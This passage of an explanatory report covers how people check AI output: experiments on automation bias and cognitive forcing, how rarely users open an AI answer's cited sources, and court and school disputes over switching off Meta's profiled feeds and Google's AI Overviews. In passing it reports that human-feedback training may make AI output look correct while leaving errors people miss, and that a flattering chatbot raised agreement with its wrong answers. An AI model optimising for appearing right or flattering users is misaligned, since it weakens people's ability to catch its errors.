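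Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent errors. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. They caught 12 of the 24 silent errors that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The drop remained statistically significant after an adjustment for task difficulty, but its size is very uncertain because those 11 tasks came from only six people. One correct result is hardly evidence that an agent has become reliable, so a user applying the rule would not relax that quickly.

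Feedback on their own results may have helped participants more. They caught 10 of 36 silent errors in the first half of the session and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen how their earlier solutions did. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Participants' confidence hardly changed.

The results that fit the rule worst come from puzzles that are very easy to check. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave used questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents for the ball. Checking that takes seconds, since the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

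In the first experiment, 238 people solving puzzles could consult an assistant running on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one at random. When people consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it about 80% of the time. They answered 31.5% of the puzzles correctly when the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 45.8% for people who had no assistant. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers than those without it (77% against 65%).

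Perhaps they had too little to lose. In a later experiment with 450 people, about half earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They overrode wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others. Shaw and Nave changed pay and feedback together, so it is unclear which helped. This group did respond as the rule implies, but they still followed more than half of the assistant's wrong answers, even though it was wrong about half the time.

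### Rare errors and smooth wording

The bookkeeper can check only the invoices the tool is likely to get wrong. Suppose she knows that the 2% tool makes all 20 of its errors on 100 handwritten invoices. If she checks only those, she spends $400, catches 16 errors and misses four. Including the cost of the missed errors, the average cost per invoice falls from $4 to $1.20. For this reason, Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, which summarises research by Bastani and Cachon, recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

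Users who check only some of an AI's answers need a way to tell which ones are likely to be wrong. People often judge AI-written text by how convincing it reads, which is a poor guide. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that longer explanations made users more confident in an answer even when the extra length didn't make it more accurate. Rewording the explanations to reflect the model's confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's.

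Training may be making AI errors harder for users to catch. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training on human feedback optimises AI-generated research to look correct to human judges, so the errors that remain are disproportionately ones that people miss. If the same holds for ordinary AI output, the chance that a user's check catches an error (*d*) falls along with the chance of an error (*p*).

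Rarity lowers *d* too. In the image-labelling experiments described in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets when targets were rarer. In one condition where 10% of the images were targets, individuals missed more than half of the targets. Combining several people's judgments usually reduced misses, but not in that condition, because voting doesn't help when most of the voters make the same mistake.

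The 80% catch rate in the example therefore looks high for a tool that seldom errs. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 39% of silent errors, and they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they failed. If the bookkeeper catches only 40% of errors, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile doubles to 5%. At an error rate of 4%, a $4 check is then worth $3.20 instead of $6.40.

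### When someone else bears the loss

So far the company has paid for both the errors and the checks, but the bookkeeper may weigh them differently. If a wrong entry only embarrasses her, and she would pay $20 to avoid that, her threshold for checking is 25%. She then won't check even the tool with a 10% error rate, and the company loses $20 per invoice instead of $8.

Her employer could pay her for accuracy, but that becomes expensive as the tool improves. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse a worker who chooses an effort level *e* between 0 and 1. Her effort costs her *c*(*e*) and gives her a chance *q*(*e*) of catching an error. If the AI is wrong with probability *p*, the final output is correct with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *q*(*e*)). In the simple case where *q*(*e*) = *e* and *c*(*e*) = *e*²/2, a worker paid *R* for each correct output does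 best by setting *e* = *pR*. To keep her catching half the errors, *R* has to be 5 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and 50 when it is wrong 1% of the time. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme that bases pay only on the accuracy of the output, the amount needed grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

According to Wharton's summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, a company may rationally prefer a less reliable AI because it keeps people more engaged. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

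Yin and colleagues propose that the employer plant errors in the AI's output on a fraction *ρ* of tasks and pay a bonus *b* for each one the worker corrects. In the simple case her effort becomes *ρb*, which doesn't depend on *p*. If 10% of tasks contain a planted error, a bonus of 5 keeps her catching half the errors however good the AI becomes. Planting also makes errors more common, which should help people spot them. But it works only if workers can't tell planted errors from real ones, and someone has to correct any planted errors they miss. It also requires an employer, so it doesn't help when someone posts a chatbot's wrong medical advice on a forum, where the readers bear the loss.

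### Slowing people down

Designers can also make it harder to accept an answer without thinking, which researchers call *cognitive forcing*. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they could see them.

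When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw the suggestion at once accepted it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people whom the interface slowed down. The slowed group still found the right ingredient on only 27% of those questions, while people with no AI found it on 49%. Across all questions, including those where the AI was right, the slowed group found the right ingredient 57% of the time and people who saw the suggestion at once found it 56% of the time, which was not a significant difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues note that slowing people down also made them reject more correct suggestions.

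The AI in that experiment was wrong on one question in four. If it had been wrong on one in fifty, users would have had far fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to wrongly reject, so the same delays might well have lowered overall accuracy.

Participants also found the slower interfaces more complex, and those who liked and trusted an interface more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait psychologists call *need for cognition*. The people most inclined to accept an answer without checking it may therefore benefit least.

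Later studies have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before judging its draft. Asking them to identify the plan's hidden assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Asking what would happen if a step changed was less effective, although participants thought it more helpful. Asking both questions was no better than asking about assumptions alone. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. According to *Who Does What?* (2026), some research has found that forcing makes automation bias worse, and forcing can contribute to alert fatigue among doctors. Requests to approve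 an AI agent's actions carry a similar risk.

On this evidence, slowing people down on every output is hard to justify. The delay adds time to every task, prevents only some errors, and is unpopular enough that many users would switch it off if they could. It makes more sense before an expensive or irreversible step, such as releasing a large payment, and when the prompt is a specific question, like Ghosh and colleagues' question about assumptions.

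Making the check easier looks more promising. Across these experiments, overreliance was lowest when the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. Real products can rarely copy this exactly, because software that could detect the wall could also reject the route. But the bookkeeper's tool could show the original invoice beside each entry with the amount highlighted, which would bring the cost of a check well below $4.

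## How often do people open the sources behind an AI answer?

Most AI search engines and chatbots now put links to their sources beside their answers, but people hardly ever open them on Google. Following a link takes a second and reading the page perhaps a minute, so this is one of the quickest ways to check an answer.

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults from March 1 to 31, 2025. They had agreed to install tracking software and belonged to a panel that the polling firm Ipsos recruits by postal address to make it representative. They made 91,121 visits to Google search pages. On April 10 and 11, the researchers repeated the searches to see which ones produced an AI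 Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows at the top of many result pages. About 18% did. The researchers then looked at what each person had done after searching.

| Next action | Pages with an AI Overview | Pages without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clicked a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked a search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The 1% may be slightly too low. Chapekis and colleagues counted only the first three cited links, the only ones a desktop page showed without a further click, and the Overview they collected in April may have differed from the one a person saw in March. Even if the true figure were 3%, people would have left the sources unopened on 97 of every 100 visits.

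### Did the Overview cause it?

The comparison between pages with and without an Overview is observational, because Google, not the researchers, decided which searches got one. Google favours longer queries and queries phrased as questions. Someone who searches for "how many feet are in a mile" is more likely to get an Overview than someone who searches for "Denver flights", but would probably have left without clicking anyway, because the answer fits on one line. Enough searches like these would produce a gap in clicks even if Overviews had no effect.

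Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the length and wording of each query and for each person's general tendency to click. The gaps remained, with searches that showed an Overview having roughly half the odds of a click on a result. However, the link between Overviews and ending the session was much weaker for queries that began with a question word. People often stop after asking a question, whether or not they see an Overview, so some of the raw gap in ended sessions probably reflects the kind of query. The researchers also couldn't adjust for things they didn't measure, such as whether the question was trivial, and they make no causal claim.

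*Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment that avoids this problem. The Washington Post ran it on its own site search in October and November 2024, with 37,561 readers. One group got the usual list of articles, and the other got the same kind of list below an AI answer that cited up to five articles. In the second group, the share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result was 21 percentage points lower, but 14% of searches led to a click on a cited article, so the AI answer reduced clicking by about seven searches in a hundred. About 21% of searches ended the session in both groups, so there is no sign that the AI answer made people leave. Readers who got AI answers also searched more often and read slightly more articles overall.

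The Post's readers opened cited sources far more often than Google's users did. They had come to a newspaper's website to read articles, and the links kept them on that site. So Google's 1% rate may not carry over to other settings.

### People who were trying to judge the answer

People may open few sources even when asked to assess an answer. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 undergraduates put questions to nine chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They told the students to study each answer and judge its accuracy, but didn't mention the references. On every chatbot, the students clicked references less often than they hovered over them. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking.

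The study is so small that a single student who clicked everything would add about eight percentage points to a chatbot's rate, so the differences between chatbots mean very little. Some students may also have known enough to judge an answer without opening the sources, since one question was why leaves change colour in the fall. Still, the rates are low for people who had been told to look for mistakes. The students gave most of the chatbots more than 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, including some whose references the researchers had rated as poor.

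A larger experiment got a different result because it tracked every page people opened. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. A button below each answer opened a Google search for the question. On each question, more than 60% of participants opened at least one other page before answering, but links in the chatbot's answers made up only 1% of the non-AI pages they visited. Going by the averages in the paper, that is about 20 visits for nearly 1,200 answers.

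People who never open the cited sources may still be checking the answer. A Google user who doubts an AI Overview can search again or scroll down to an ordinary result, and the Pew figures don't count either action as opening a source. These may be better checks than opening a cited source, because the model did not select the pages.

Yazan and colleagues mainly tested whether a friendly chatbot makes people less careful. Half of the participants got one that used emojis and began its answers with "Amazing question!" They checked about as often as the others, but when the chatbot was wrong, they had about twice the odds of agreeing with it. The evidence for this difference is only moderately strong (*p* = 0.03), and their accuracy was not significantly lower. Visiting a larger number of ordinary web pages didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the researchers chose questions on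 which web pages disagree.

### What people say they do

In surveys, nearly everyone says they check AI answers at least sometimes. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who use AI chatbots at least once a month. 947 said they verify some answers but not all, 39 said they never do and 14 said they always do. Reviewing the AI's sources was one of the most common methods they reported. This is compatible with the Pew data, since a person who opens one source in a hundred can truthfully say they check sometimes. In a separate set of interviews, one participant said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

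Researchers have more reason than most people to check references, but many don't. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) report 94 valid survey responses, mostly from people in computer science. Among the 30 who answered as peer reviewers, seven said they check a paper's reference list carefully, 18 skim it and five don't look at it. The paper combines the last two groups to report that 76.7% of reviewers do not check references thoroughly. Only two of the 30 said they frequently click a reference link to see whether the cited paper exists. Of all 94 respondents, 39 admitted to pasting in reference entries without checking them. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 13 said they had cited a paper that an AI suggested without reading it in full.

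Thirty reviewers is a small group, and people tend to overstate how diligent they are. But the published record also suggests that checking is patchy. Xu and colleagues ran software over 56,381 conference papers and found 604 with at least one reference that was untraceable or had a wrong title. The share averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. The timing fits the spread of AI writing tools but doesn't prove that they caused the rise. Sixteen people took about a month to check the 2,530 references the software flagged, which makes the reviewers' habits easier to understand.

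### When not clicking makes sense

Perhaps most people who skip the sources are right to, since many answers are correct and many searches are too trivial to justify checking the source. Someone who wants to know an actor's age, for example, gains almost nothing by opening the cited page.

Search companies call it "good abandonment" when a user gets what they need from the results page and leaves without clicking. To measure how common this is, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, nearly all at Microsoft, asked trained judges to review recordings and activity logs of search sessions (*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, 2026). The judges rated 53.2% of the 1,895 queries without a click as successful. The sample deliberately included many difficult sessions, so the share in ordinary use could well be higher.

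But the judges inferred success from behaviour, without asking users or testing whether the answers were true. In Hwang and colleagues' model, the signs of success are time spent on the results page, little scanning and no struggle to rephrase the query. Someone who reads a false answer, believes it and leaves shows the same signs.

Researchers can't tell whether people are sensibly skipping sources or trusting the answers too much unless they know, for each search, whether the answer was right, how much harm a mistake would have done, and whether the user checked it in any way. The Pew data include none of this. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 Overviews are wrong and that people open a source on 10 of the 1,000. All ten clicks might fall on wrong answers if users are good at noticing them, compared with an average of only 0.5 if they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Even in the first case,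 users would open no source for 40 wrong answers, but this would hardly matter if all 40 were about trivia.

Yazan and colleagues come closest to having the data this question needs, because they chose at random which answers would be wrong. Participants did not check wrong answers more often than right ones. Checking depended on the person, with 82 people opening ordinary web pages on all six questions and 63 on none. Participants who trusted chatbots more in general checked less.

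There are two reasons to doubt that the people who never checked were over-trusting the AI, although it looks that way. The researchers had chosen wrong answers that sound plausible, so participants had few clues that anything was wrong. The reward for accuracy was also small, at ten pence per question, or about half a minute's pay at the study's rate of £12.50 an hour, so someone who only cared about the money may have been better off not checking. In Warren and colleagues' survey, 38.9% of people said that an important or high-stakes subject motivates them to double-check. An experiment could test whether it does by varying the stakes and leaving visible clues in some of the wrong answers.

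### What opening the link can confirm

The AI layer chooses the pages it cites, so they have the same weakness as the rows behind the refund total. The model usually writes its answer from those pages, so their agreement with it is little evidence of what other pages say. This choice also affects what people read. In the Washington Post experiment, many readers who would have clicked an ordinary result opened a cited article instead. The cited articles they opened covered less popular topics than the other articles they read, which seems harmless, but on a disputed question the same shift could lead readers to one side's pages. Readers can avoid the model's selection by using an ordinary list of results or turning off the AI answer, though the search engine still ranks the pages they see.

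The source may also fail to support the claim, or may not exist at all. When Xu and colleagues asked 13 language models for references in 40 areas of computer science, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them, depending on the model. Letting a model search the web does not entirely solve this. Yazan and colleagues' chatbot could search but still sometimes gave broken links, so the researchers regenerated its answers until every link worked.

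A dead link is easier to notice than a real page that says something close to the claim without supporting it. One of Yazan and colleagues' questions asked in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot wrongly answered 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis without calling it a human right. According to the researchers, France was the first to officially recognise it as one, in 2009. A user who opens a page about Estonia and sees the right topic and the year 2000 will probably feel reassured. To catch the error, she has to notice that the page never mentions a human right, and then look for a different source.

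Some of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed wanted chatbots to quote the exact passage behind each claim. That would make a mismatch like this one easier to see, because the user could compare two sentences instead of searching a whole page, but quoting would not affect which page the chatbot cites.

### Citations that nobody opens

A citation can also affect people who ignore the link. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people typed in ten questions of their own in March 2024 and rated their trust in ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five small numbers after the answer and could hover over a number to see a web address. For some participants, the addresses came at random from other people's questions.

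Ding and colleagues report that participants hovered over a citation on only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, or about 10%, so most ratings of those answers came from people who had seen only the citation number. Participants still trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, and one citation raised trust as much as five. Random citations also raised trust, though less than relevant ones. The researchers' software found the relevant citations by searching Google for text that ChatGPT had already written, so even these were not the sources of the answers.

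The extra trust seems to disappear when people check the citations. People who checked random citations rated the answers 7.55 on average, against 7.73 for answers with no citations, not a significant difference. There were few such cases, and the people who checked may have been more doubtful to begin with.

Warren and colleagues found much weaker effects in a later experiment with 5,151 US adults. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some screenshots included source icons, some had a label or percentage for the chatbot's confidence, and some had neither. Nobody could open the sources, so any effect of the icons had to come from seeing them. People who saw source icons alone did not trust the answer significantly more than people who saw no indicator. Perhaps users had become used to citations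 by mid-2025, or perhaps a single screenshot of somebody else's question is too dull to affect trust much. On this evidence, citations may reassure people who never open them, but the effect is probably small.

In the same experiment, participants rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy on average, and wrong answers 3.63. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose of the drug five times too high. If people can barely tell from the text which answers are wrong, they have little to guide them in choosing which sources to open.

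## Can users find the off switch, and does it stay off?

People who distrust the pages an AI has picked for them can try to switch the AI off. Many products have a setting for this, but it may be of little use. It may be hidden in a menu the user never opens, or it may reset, so that the AI is back the next day. Switching off the AI may also disable other functions. Or the company may bundle the AI with something the user needs, so she must take both or neither.

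A user lacks epistemic access to a hidden setting, since she can't use a remedy she doesn't know about, and a setting that resets lacks persistence. The other two are harder to classify. Sterz and colleagues count an unattractive option as a real one, so a user who can drop the AI only by giving up half the app still has causal power. But the company decides how much she must give up to use it.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

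By default, Meta's Facebook and Instagram fill their feeds by *profiling*, which here means using data about each user to choose which posts they see. Both also offer feeds that don't use profiling, such as one that shows posts in chronological order. A Dutch lawsuit has centered on how hard it was for users to reach those feeds and stay there.

Three articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's law on online platforms, apply here. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems, the software that selects and orders posts. Article 27 requires platforms to explain how these systems work, and Article 27(3) requires them to let users reach the choice between options directly and easily. Article 25 bans *dark patterns*, designs that mislead users or impair their ability to choose freely.

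In April 2025, the Dutch digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom and other European groups complained about Meta to the Irish regulator. Bits of Freedom also put its demands to Meta directly, and when talks failed it went to the District Court of Amsterdam (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). It used summary proceedings, a fast procedure for provisional orders, because Dutch parliamentary elections were due on October 29, 2025. The courts have dealt with its main complaints as follows.

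| Complaint | Result |
| --- | --- |
| The feed without profiling is hard to find on Instagram's Android home page, on Facebook's home page, and in the short-video section (Reels) of both. | The first court ordered Meta to make it directly and easily accessible. |
| The profiled feed comes back when the user reopens the app or moves to another section. | The first court ordered Meta to keep the user's choice. |
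| In Instagram's iPhone app and its comment sections, the option is behind a small "v" that users may not understand. | The appeal court disagreed. |
| Other functions disappear when the user chooses a feed without profiling. | Neither court ruled on it. |

The first court ruled on October 2, 2025. On the resetting feed, it reasoned that someone who has chosen a feed without profiling doesn't change her mind just by moving to another part of the app. Making her choose again each time leads to "choice fatigue", which the court held was contrary to Article 25 and to the purpose of the other two. A user who opened Instagram ten times a day would have had to make the same choice at least ten times. Each choice would have taken a second or two, but forgetting once would have put her back in the profiled feed.

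The court gave Meta two weeks to comply, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

Meta argued that any order should apply only until the elections, because the matter would not be urgent afterwards, and that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. In *Ineffective by design*, Fabbri takes the two arguments together as a clear sign that Meta did not intend to comply. That may go too far, since Meta could have sincerely believed both. But the elections were less than four weeks away, so if the court had accepted both arguments, the order would have expired before any user benefited from it.

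Meta also argued that the European Commission and European regulators should decide the question, not courts in individual countries. Fabbri calls this legally unsound, because private parties can also enforce the DSA through the courts. Meta does have a practical point, though, since it now has to run one design in the Netherlands and another in the rest of the EU, and a court elsewhere could require a third.

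On October 28, the day before the elections, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the redesign on January 6, 2026. That was 96 days after the ruling, about half the shortest time Meta had said it would need. The estimate had some basis, though, because about 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta dealt with bugs.

### What the appeal decided

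The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) ruled on March 10. Meta had already withdrawn its more fundamental objections, one day before the hearing according to Fabbri. In this appeal it no longer contested that its feeds had broken the DSA, though it still disagrees and intends to argue the point in full proceedings. The judgment therefore leaves the first court's finding in place without examining it. The remaining dispute was mostly about urgency and penalties. Meta lost on urgency because the court held that the claims are urgent by nature, since they aim to stop an ongoing violation and protect users' freedom to gather information.

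The court also doubled the ceiling on penalties, the most Meta could owe for failing to comply, to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old ceiling after 50 days, and further delay would have cost it nothing more. Under the new ceiling, penalties can accrue for 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for a ceiling of €100 million, or 1,000 days of penalties, but the court thought this unnecessary in the current situation.

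The court accepted Meta's explanation that the "v" beside the words "For You" is a downward arrow, a common sign for a menu. It considered it plausible enough, for a provisional ruling, that users understand how to switch. The judgment mentions no test with users. Meta presumably knows how many people tap the arrow, and that number would have been better evidence than either side's opinion of the symbol.

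The complaint about missing functions failed on procedural grounds, because Bits of Freedom described the problem without making a demand about it and did not correct this on appeal. Fabbri writes that the first court agreed with Bits of Freedom's arguments, but it made no order on this complaint. So it is still unclear whether a platform may keep an option visible and permanent while making it worse to use. This seems to be the biggest gap in the ruling, because a company that has to stop hiding a feed could still make it unattractive.

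Meta has since taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, as Bits of Freedom announced on May 21, 2026. That court checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. The Supreme Court could still overturn the first court's requirement that each user's choice persist. If Meta wins, Fabbri notes, Dutch users may get back the design that the rest of the EU still has.

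### Searching without AI

Google offers no setting that turns off AI Overviews, but it does offer a Web filter that reduces the results page to a list of links. The filter has three of the four faults. It is one of several tabs on the results page and is often inside the "More" menu, so many people will never notice it. It applies to one search at a time, so the next search brings the Overview back. It also removes maps, image results and other things a user may want. Users can make the filter permanent by changing the address their browser uses for searches, but most don't have the technical knowledge to do this.

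The alternative is to change search engines. Microsoft introduced controls over AI in Bing in 2026, and DuckDuckGo lets users turn off its AI answers. Changing the browser's default engine takes a minute, and the new setting usually lasts. But the user gives up Google's results, which she may have had no complaint about.

### Google's offer to schools

Schools have less freedom than individual users because their lessons, laptops and accounts often depend on one company. A lawsuit alleges that Google's low-cost Chromebook laptops are in about 80% of American classrooms, according to ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). In August 2026, Google said it had turned on its Gemini chatbot for many students who use Google Classroom, its software for lessons and homework. In September, New York and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States,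 announced one-year bans on student use of generative AI. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles' covers every grade.

One reason to want AI out of search is that it can do students' homework. Common Sense Media's *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* reports that Google's AI search features completed all 180 assignments its testers tried, and that they failed tests for severe harms, such as missing signs of suicide risk. It also says that no parent, administrator or student can switch these features off. Google told Education Week (2026) that it could not reproduce many of the results, that AI in Search helps young people learn, and that parents have controls to turn Search off. Those controls remove the whole search engine along with the AI summaries.

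Phillips (2026), Google's vice president for education, announced new controls for schools on November 3 in *Designing responsible AI for learning*. Search, Gemini and two related products will be "entirely off" for students until administrators turn them on, according to the wording quoted by Schwartz (2026) in *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*. The change takes effect early in 2027. *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026) explains that schools can have Search without Gemini, but not without Search's own AI features.

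Google gave two main reasons. Phillips told *The New York Times* that "Search and AI are deeply integrated", and the company has said it cannot take AI out of its search products. Google also described the plan as "more choice, not less" (quoted in Rogelberg, 2026, *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*). That description is fair for the chatbot, because Google had turned Gemini on for many students in August, and under the new plan nobody gets it unless an administrator decides they should.

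The new default for Search works against schools that want to avoid AI. If an administrator does nothing, the school loses the search engine, but turning it on also turns on AI Overviews. A district that doesn't want the Overviews will still turn Search on if it values the search engine more than it dislikes them. If Google then reports that most districts have enabled AI in Search, the figure will include districts that didn't want the Overviews.

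### How Los Angeles removed the summaries

Events in Los Angeles soon cast doubt on the claim that Google can't separate the two. Members of a parents' group spoke at a meeting of the Los Angeles school board's AI committee on Friday, November 13, and by Monday the AI Overviews had disappeared from students' devices. The district said it had suspended them temporarily to keep students' experiences "age-appropriate and safe". It probably used another company's filtering tool, according to Ortutay, Gecker and Mumphrey (2026), in *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*. They also report that Fairfax County in Virginia has developed browser plug-ins that do the same, and that Los Angeles had already disabled AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, at the start of the school year.

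If a school district can remove the summaries over a weekend, Google can surely leave them out. "Deeply integrated" could still be true in other senses. AI may also affect the ranking, and a second version of Search would cost money to maintain. Jose Antonio Bowen, a consultant on classroom technology whom Rogelberg interviewed, thinks integrating AI reduces Google's internal costs. But the districts were asking for search without AI-written answers, and cost is a more convincing reason for not offering that than impossibility. Hundreds of Google employees signed a petition asking the company to let schools turn off the AI features and keep Search.

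The workaround gives Los Angeles less control than an official switch would. Ortutay and colleagues could not find out how long the district plans to keep the summaries off. A filter that hides part of another company's page may also stop working when that company redesigns the page. The announced plan does not guarantee that a district can turn Search on next year and keep filtering out its AI.

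The district's stronger position comes from being able to switch search engines. Its chief information officer, Jack Kelanic, told a committee meeting, "We can change the default search engine literally overnight." The plan withholds Search but leaves Docs and Classroom available, so a district can change engines without replacing all its other software. *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?* (Merod, 2026) reports that a board member, Kelly Gonez, nevertheless described the announcement as an effort to "hold school districts hostage". Both may be right, since changing a setting is quick, but teachers have built lessons around Google, and the replacement may have AI answers of its own.

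Chicago's school district is trying both routes. Its chief information officer told a board committee on December 3 that his office would update its filters that night, test them for a week and then block AI summaries across the district, as Kelleher (2026) reports in *Parents Push Limits on AI, Screens*. His office has also begun to look at other search engines.

Google had not withdrawn the plan by early December. Parents from eight states sued the company in federal court in Texas on December 1, without asking for money. According to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026), they want the court to make Google disable the AI features in its education products. Some members of Congress have asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate whether Google is using its dominance in search to coerce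 schools. In response to the lawsuit, Google said that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims.

The parents are asking for more than an off switch, since a school that likes the AI features would apparently lose them too. The Los Angeles filter has a similar effect on a smaller scale, because students who found the summaries useful can't turn them back on. In a district that accepts Google's terms, students can't turn the summaries off. In both cases an institution has made the choice, and students can't override it.

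### How many people switch?

Most users stay with the default when they can choose. In a 2023 sample of X (formerly Twitter) users, 24% were on the chronological feed. Earlier research estimated that 1 to 10% of Twitter users opted out of the ranked feed. When asked, roughly 20% of people say they would opt out.

The 24% is close to what people say they want, and the older figures are well below it. The 24% may be higher because X shows its two feeds as neighbouring tabs, so users can see the alternative and switch with one tap. But the comparison is suggestive at most, because the samples come from different years and may include different kinds of people, and someone who is on a feed when researchers ask may not have opted out for good.

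Hidden like counts show the effect of defaults more clearly. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% had like counts hidden, compared with 35% when it was on by default, a share nearly 50 times as large.

We can also use those two numbers to estimate what people want, if we assume that the default applied to everyone and that the users in the two cases were alike. Out of 1,000 users, about 7 hide like counts that are visible by default. If the counts are hidden by default, 350 leave them hidden and 650 bring them back. So about 7 people will make an effort to hide the counts, 650 will make an effort to see them, and the remaining 343 will keep whichever default they are given.

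The 343 people may be indifferent, unaware of the setting, or too busy to look for it. If all of them would rather see the counts, the demand for hiding is 0.7%, and if all of them would rather not, it is 35%. The opt-in figure alone can't narrow that range. It also doesn't show that 650 people actively want the counts, a real sign of satisfaction that appears only when the default is reversed.

Researchers mostly have data from feeds where ranking is the default and users must choose to turn it off. An opt-out rate of 1 to 10% is therefore roughly a minimum for the share of users who prefer a feed without ranking. To find the maximum, a platform would have to make the chronological feed the default and count how many people switch back to ranking.

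### Satisfied or obstructed?

Small obstacles can leave a setting with very few users even when many people want it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 users want a feed without profiling, in line with what people say, but only 100 of them find the setting. If the app resets the setting every time it opens, and each of them has a 90% chance of choosing it again, the chance of doing so ten times in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Only about 35 people would then have kept their choice through all ten openings. The platform could report that 3.5% of users want the option when the true figure is 20%.

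The numbers are invented, but Meta's old design in the Netherlands had both obstacles. So low use of the setting was poor evidence that Dutch users were happy with profiling.

Blaming obstruction for the whole gap would be just as hasty. People overstate in surveys what they will do, and some who try a chronological feed will find it dull and go back. A lasting setting can also exaggerate demand, because people who switch once out of curiosity and forget about it stay on the new feed. Under the Dutch order, users who do nothing keep the feed they last chose, which seems fairer than always returning them to the one Meta chose.

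The Netherlands is now the obvious place to find out, because the order applies only there. Meta could compare Dutch use of feeds without profiling before and after January 6, 2026, then compare that change with the change in Belgium, where the old design remains. If use rose from 2% to 12% among Dutch users and stayed at 2% among Belgians, obstruction would account for most of the difference. If Dutch use hardly changed, satisfaction would look more likely, although the missing functions could also be putting people off.

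Neither the appeal judgment nor Fabbri gives figures for Dutch use since the redesign, and Fabbri ends by asking whether users will use the control they have won. The European Commission was also short of such data, and in August 2025 it invited bids for research to help it learn, among other things, how often people switch to a recommender system without profiling.

The option would still have value if few people used it, since an exit can matter even to people who never use it. A small percentage of a very large platform's users is also a lot of people. When Meta pointed out that only about 4% of users were still waiting for the redesign, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal replied that this was a significant number in absolute terms.

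## Does leaving the AI's filter undo its effects?

A filter can still affect a user after she turns it off, even if it stays off, if it has already changed her opinions or the accounts she follows. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed.

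The researchers randomly assigned active users in the United States to one feed or the other. They offered participants $2.50 to use the assigned feed for about seven weeks and then answer a survey, and 4,965 people finished. About 85% said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time.

About a quarter of the participants started on the chronological feed and the rest on the ranked one. The researchers could therefore compare people who switched the algorithm on with people who stayed on the chronological feed, and people who switched it off with people who stayed on the ranked feed.

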